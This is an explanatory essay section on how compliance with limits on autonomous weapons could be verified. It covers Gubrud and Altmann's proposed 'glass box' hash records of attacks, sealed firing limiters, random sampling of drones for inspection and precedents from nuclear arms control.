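### Why compliance is hard to check

Suppose a treaty required a person to renew a drone's permission after every two attacks. An inspector who examined the drone would find a camera, a computer, a radio and missiles. The same parts could belong to a remotely piloted drone, an autonomous drone with the two-attack limit, or an autonomous drone without it.

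*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, points out that a total ban on armed vehicles without crews would be simple to verify, because inspectors could see that a vehicle has no room for a person. A treaty that permits remote control but forbids autonomous attacks is much harder to verify, because a weapon that can already find, track and rank targets may need only a change to a software setting to start attacking them by itself.

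Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify by inspecting a weapon's software that it contains no autonomous option, and they expect governments to reject such inspections as far too intrusive. Even if an inspector could read every line, the owner could load a different program the next day.

Some evidence is harder to hide. The investigators at Zaporizhzhia found no control antennas in the wreckage, and a drone that can't receive orders must act without them. This method can't show whether a drone that has a radio was using it. Gubrud and Altmann also expect militarily powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive development and testing, which a state would struggle to conceal. That work is easier to conceal for the small drones of 2026, because their makers can use commercial computers and test the drones in a field.

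### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed to check individual attacks afterwards. Their treaty would require a person to choose every target, with an exception for supervised defences against incoming fire. Each operator's console and each weapon would carry a "glass box", a recording device whose hardware and software are open to everyone. It would work as follows:

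1. The console stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, the glass box calculates a "hash" of this record and stores it with the time. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing even one bit of the record would produce a different one.
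3. The console sends the hash and the time to the glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically check the boxes and copy the hashes. The state keeps the records themselves.

If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation can ask the state for the record. The organisation then recomputes the hash and compares it with its copy. With a modern 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered record would match is about 1 in 10^77. If the weapon fired before anyone gave the order, or if no order exists, the attack was probably autonomous. The hashes alone don't reveal what the records contain, so the state gives away no secrets until there is something to investigate.

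The same boxes could check a cap on how many attacks a weapon may make before a human must re-authorise it. Suppose a drone needs new permission after every two attacks, and its box records an authorisation at 12:00, attacks at 12:04, 12:09 and 12:11, and another authorisation at 12:15. An inspector can see from these times, without any video, that the third attack broke the rule.

However, a matching hash proves only that nobody has altered the record since the attack, not that the record was accurate to begin with or that the operator was paying attention. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. If an operator approved every suggestion in half a second, the records would still pass this check. Video of the screen would at least show how long the operator looked at it.

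Another difficulty is that a cheap drone that explodes on its target destroys its own box. The console's copy survives, but if a state denies that the drone was ever registered, there may be nothing left to compare it with. The scheme also depends on states admitting inspectors to military sites, which a country at war is unlikely to do. Gubrud and Altmann called their design a "conceptual sketch". The Senate's proposal for records of targeting decisions resembles the design's first step, but the records would stay inside the American government.

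Later researchers have looked for limits that are easier to observe. Scharre and Megan Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) suggests that states could regulate the physical characteristics of AI-enabled weapons instead of their software. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a brief for CSET, considers technical ways to inspect military AI systems and monitor them continuously. Neither approach solves the problem that software is easy to copy and change.

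### A magazine, a sealed limiter and a software setting

A cap of two attacks can take several forms, which differ greatly in how well an outsider could check them. The times in the table assume a fleet of 500 drones and ten technicians who need an hour to replace each limiter.

| Form of the cap | What an inspector can check | How the owner could remove it | Time to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
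| Room for only two missiles | Count the mounts | Build and fit new mounts | Weeks or months |
| Sealed limiter between software and firing circuit | Examine the seal and request a third shot in a test | Break the seal and replace or bypass the limiter | About 50 hours |
| Setting in the targeting software | Read a value on a screen, which may be false | Send an update | Minutes |

Nuclear arms control offers some experience with the first form. Under New START, an American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. The US Air Force also welded sleeves into the mounts of its B-1B bombers so that the bombers could no longer carry nuclear cruise missiles, and Russian inspectors could look at the modified mounts. A country could alter a drone's missile mounts in the same way and let inspectors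 check them.

A weapon's hardware can also limit the time and area in which it operates. A HARM missile stays in the air for only a few minutes, whatever its software does. An inspector could measure a drone's fuel tank or battery and calculate roughly how far it can fly. But the limit applies to every mission, so a commander who needs a longer search has to use a different drone.

Sealed limiters are more flexible, and inspectors wouldn't have to test every one. If a state has secretly altered 50 of its 500 drones, inspectors who test 28 chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone. If the state has altered only five, inspectors would need to test about 225 for the same chance. Small-scale cheating is hard to catch, but five drones without a cap would also give the state much less of an advantage than 50 would.

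The inspectors would need to know that the limiter they test is the only path to the firing circuit. A hidden second wire would bypass the limiter and leave its seal intact. To look for one, inspectors might have to open the drone and study its electronics, which its owner may want to keep secret. An open design like the glass box would help, because both sides could agree on the limiter's circuit in advance and inspect only the parts that connect to it.

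A fleet cap depends on how many drones a state launches and on the counter they share, so inspecting single drones cannot verify it. Inspectors would also have to know how many drones exist. Counting them is feasible for bombers and warships, which are large, expensive and few, but close to hopeless for quadcopters that fit in a rucksack and that both sides in Ukraine use by the million.

States sometimes obey rules even when nobody checks compliance. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays can't detect and on blinding lasers, none of which has any compliance measures. But those weapons offered little military advantage, whereas an army might gain a good deal by removing the limits on its autonomous weapons during a battle.

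An army can have its own reasons to keep a limiter on its drones. The Pentagon gave up LOCAAS without any treaty because its leaders feared unintended engagements, and a limiter protects an army's troops from their own drones even if the enemy has none. That reason is strongest when friendly or allied forces are nearby, and much weaker when the only people within range are enemy soldiers and civilians. Outside inspection would be most needed in the second case, and hardest to get.
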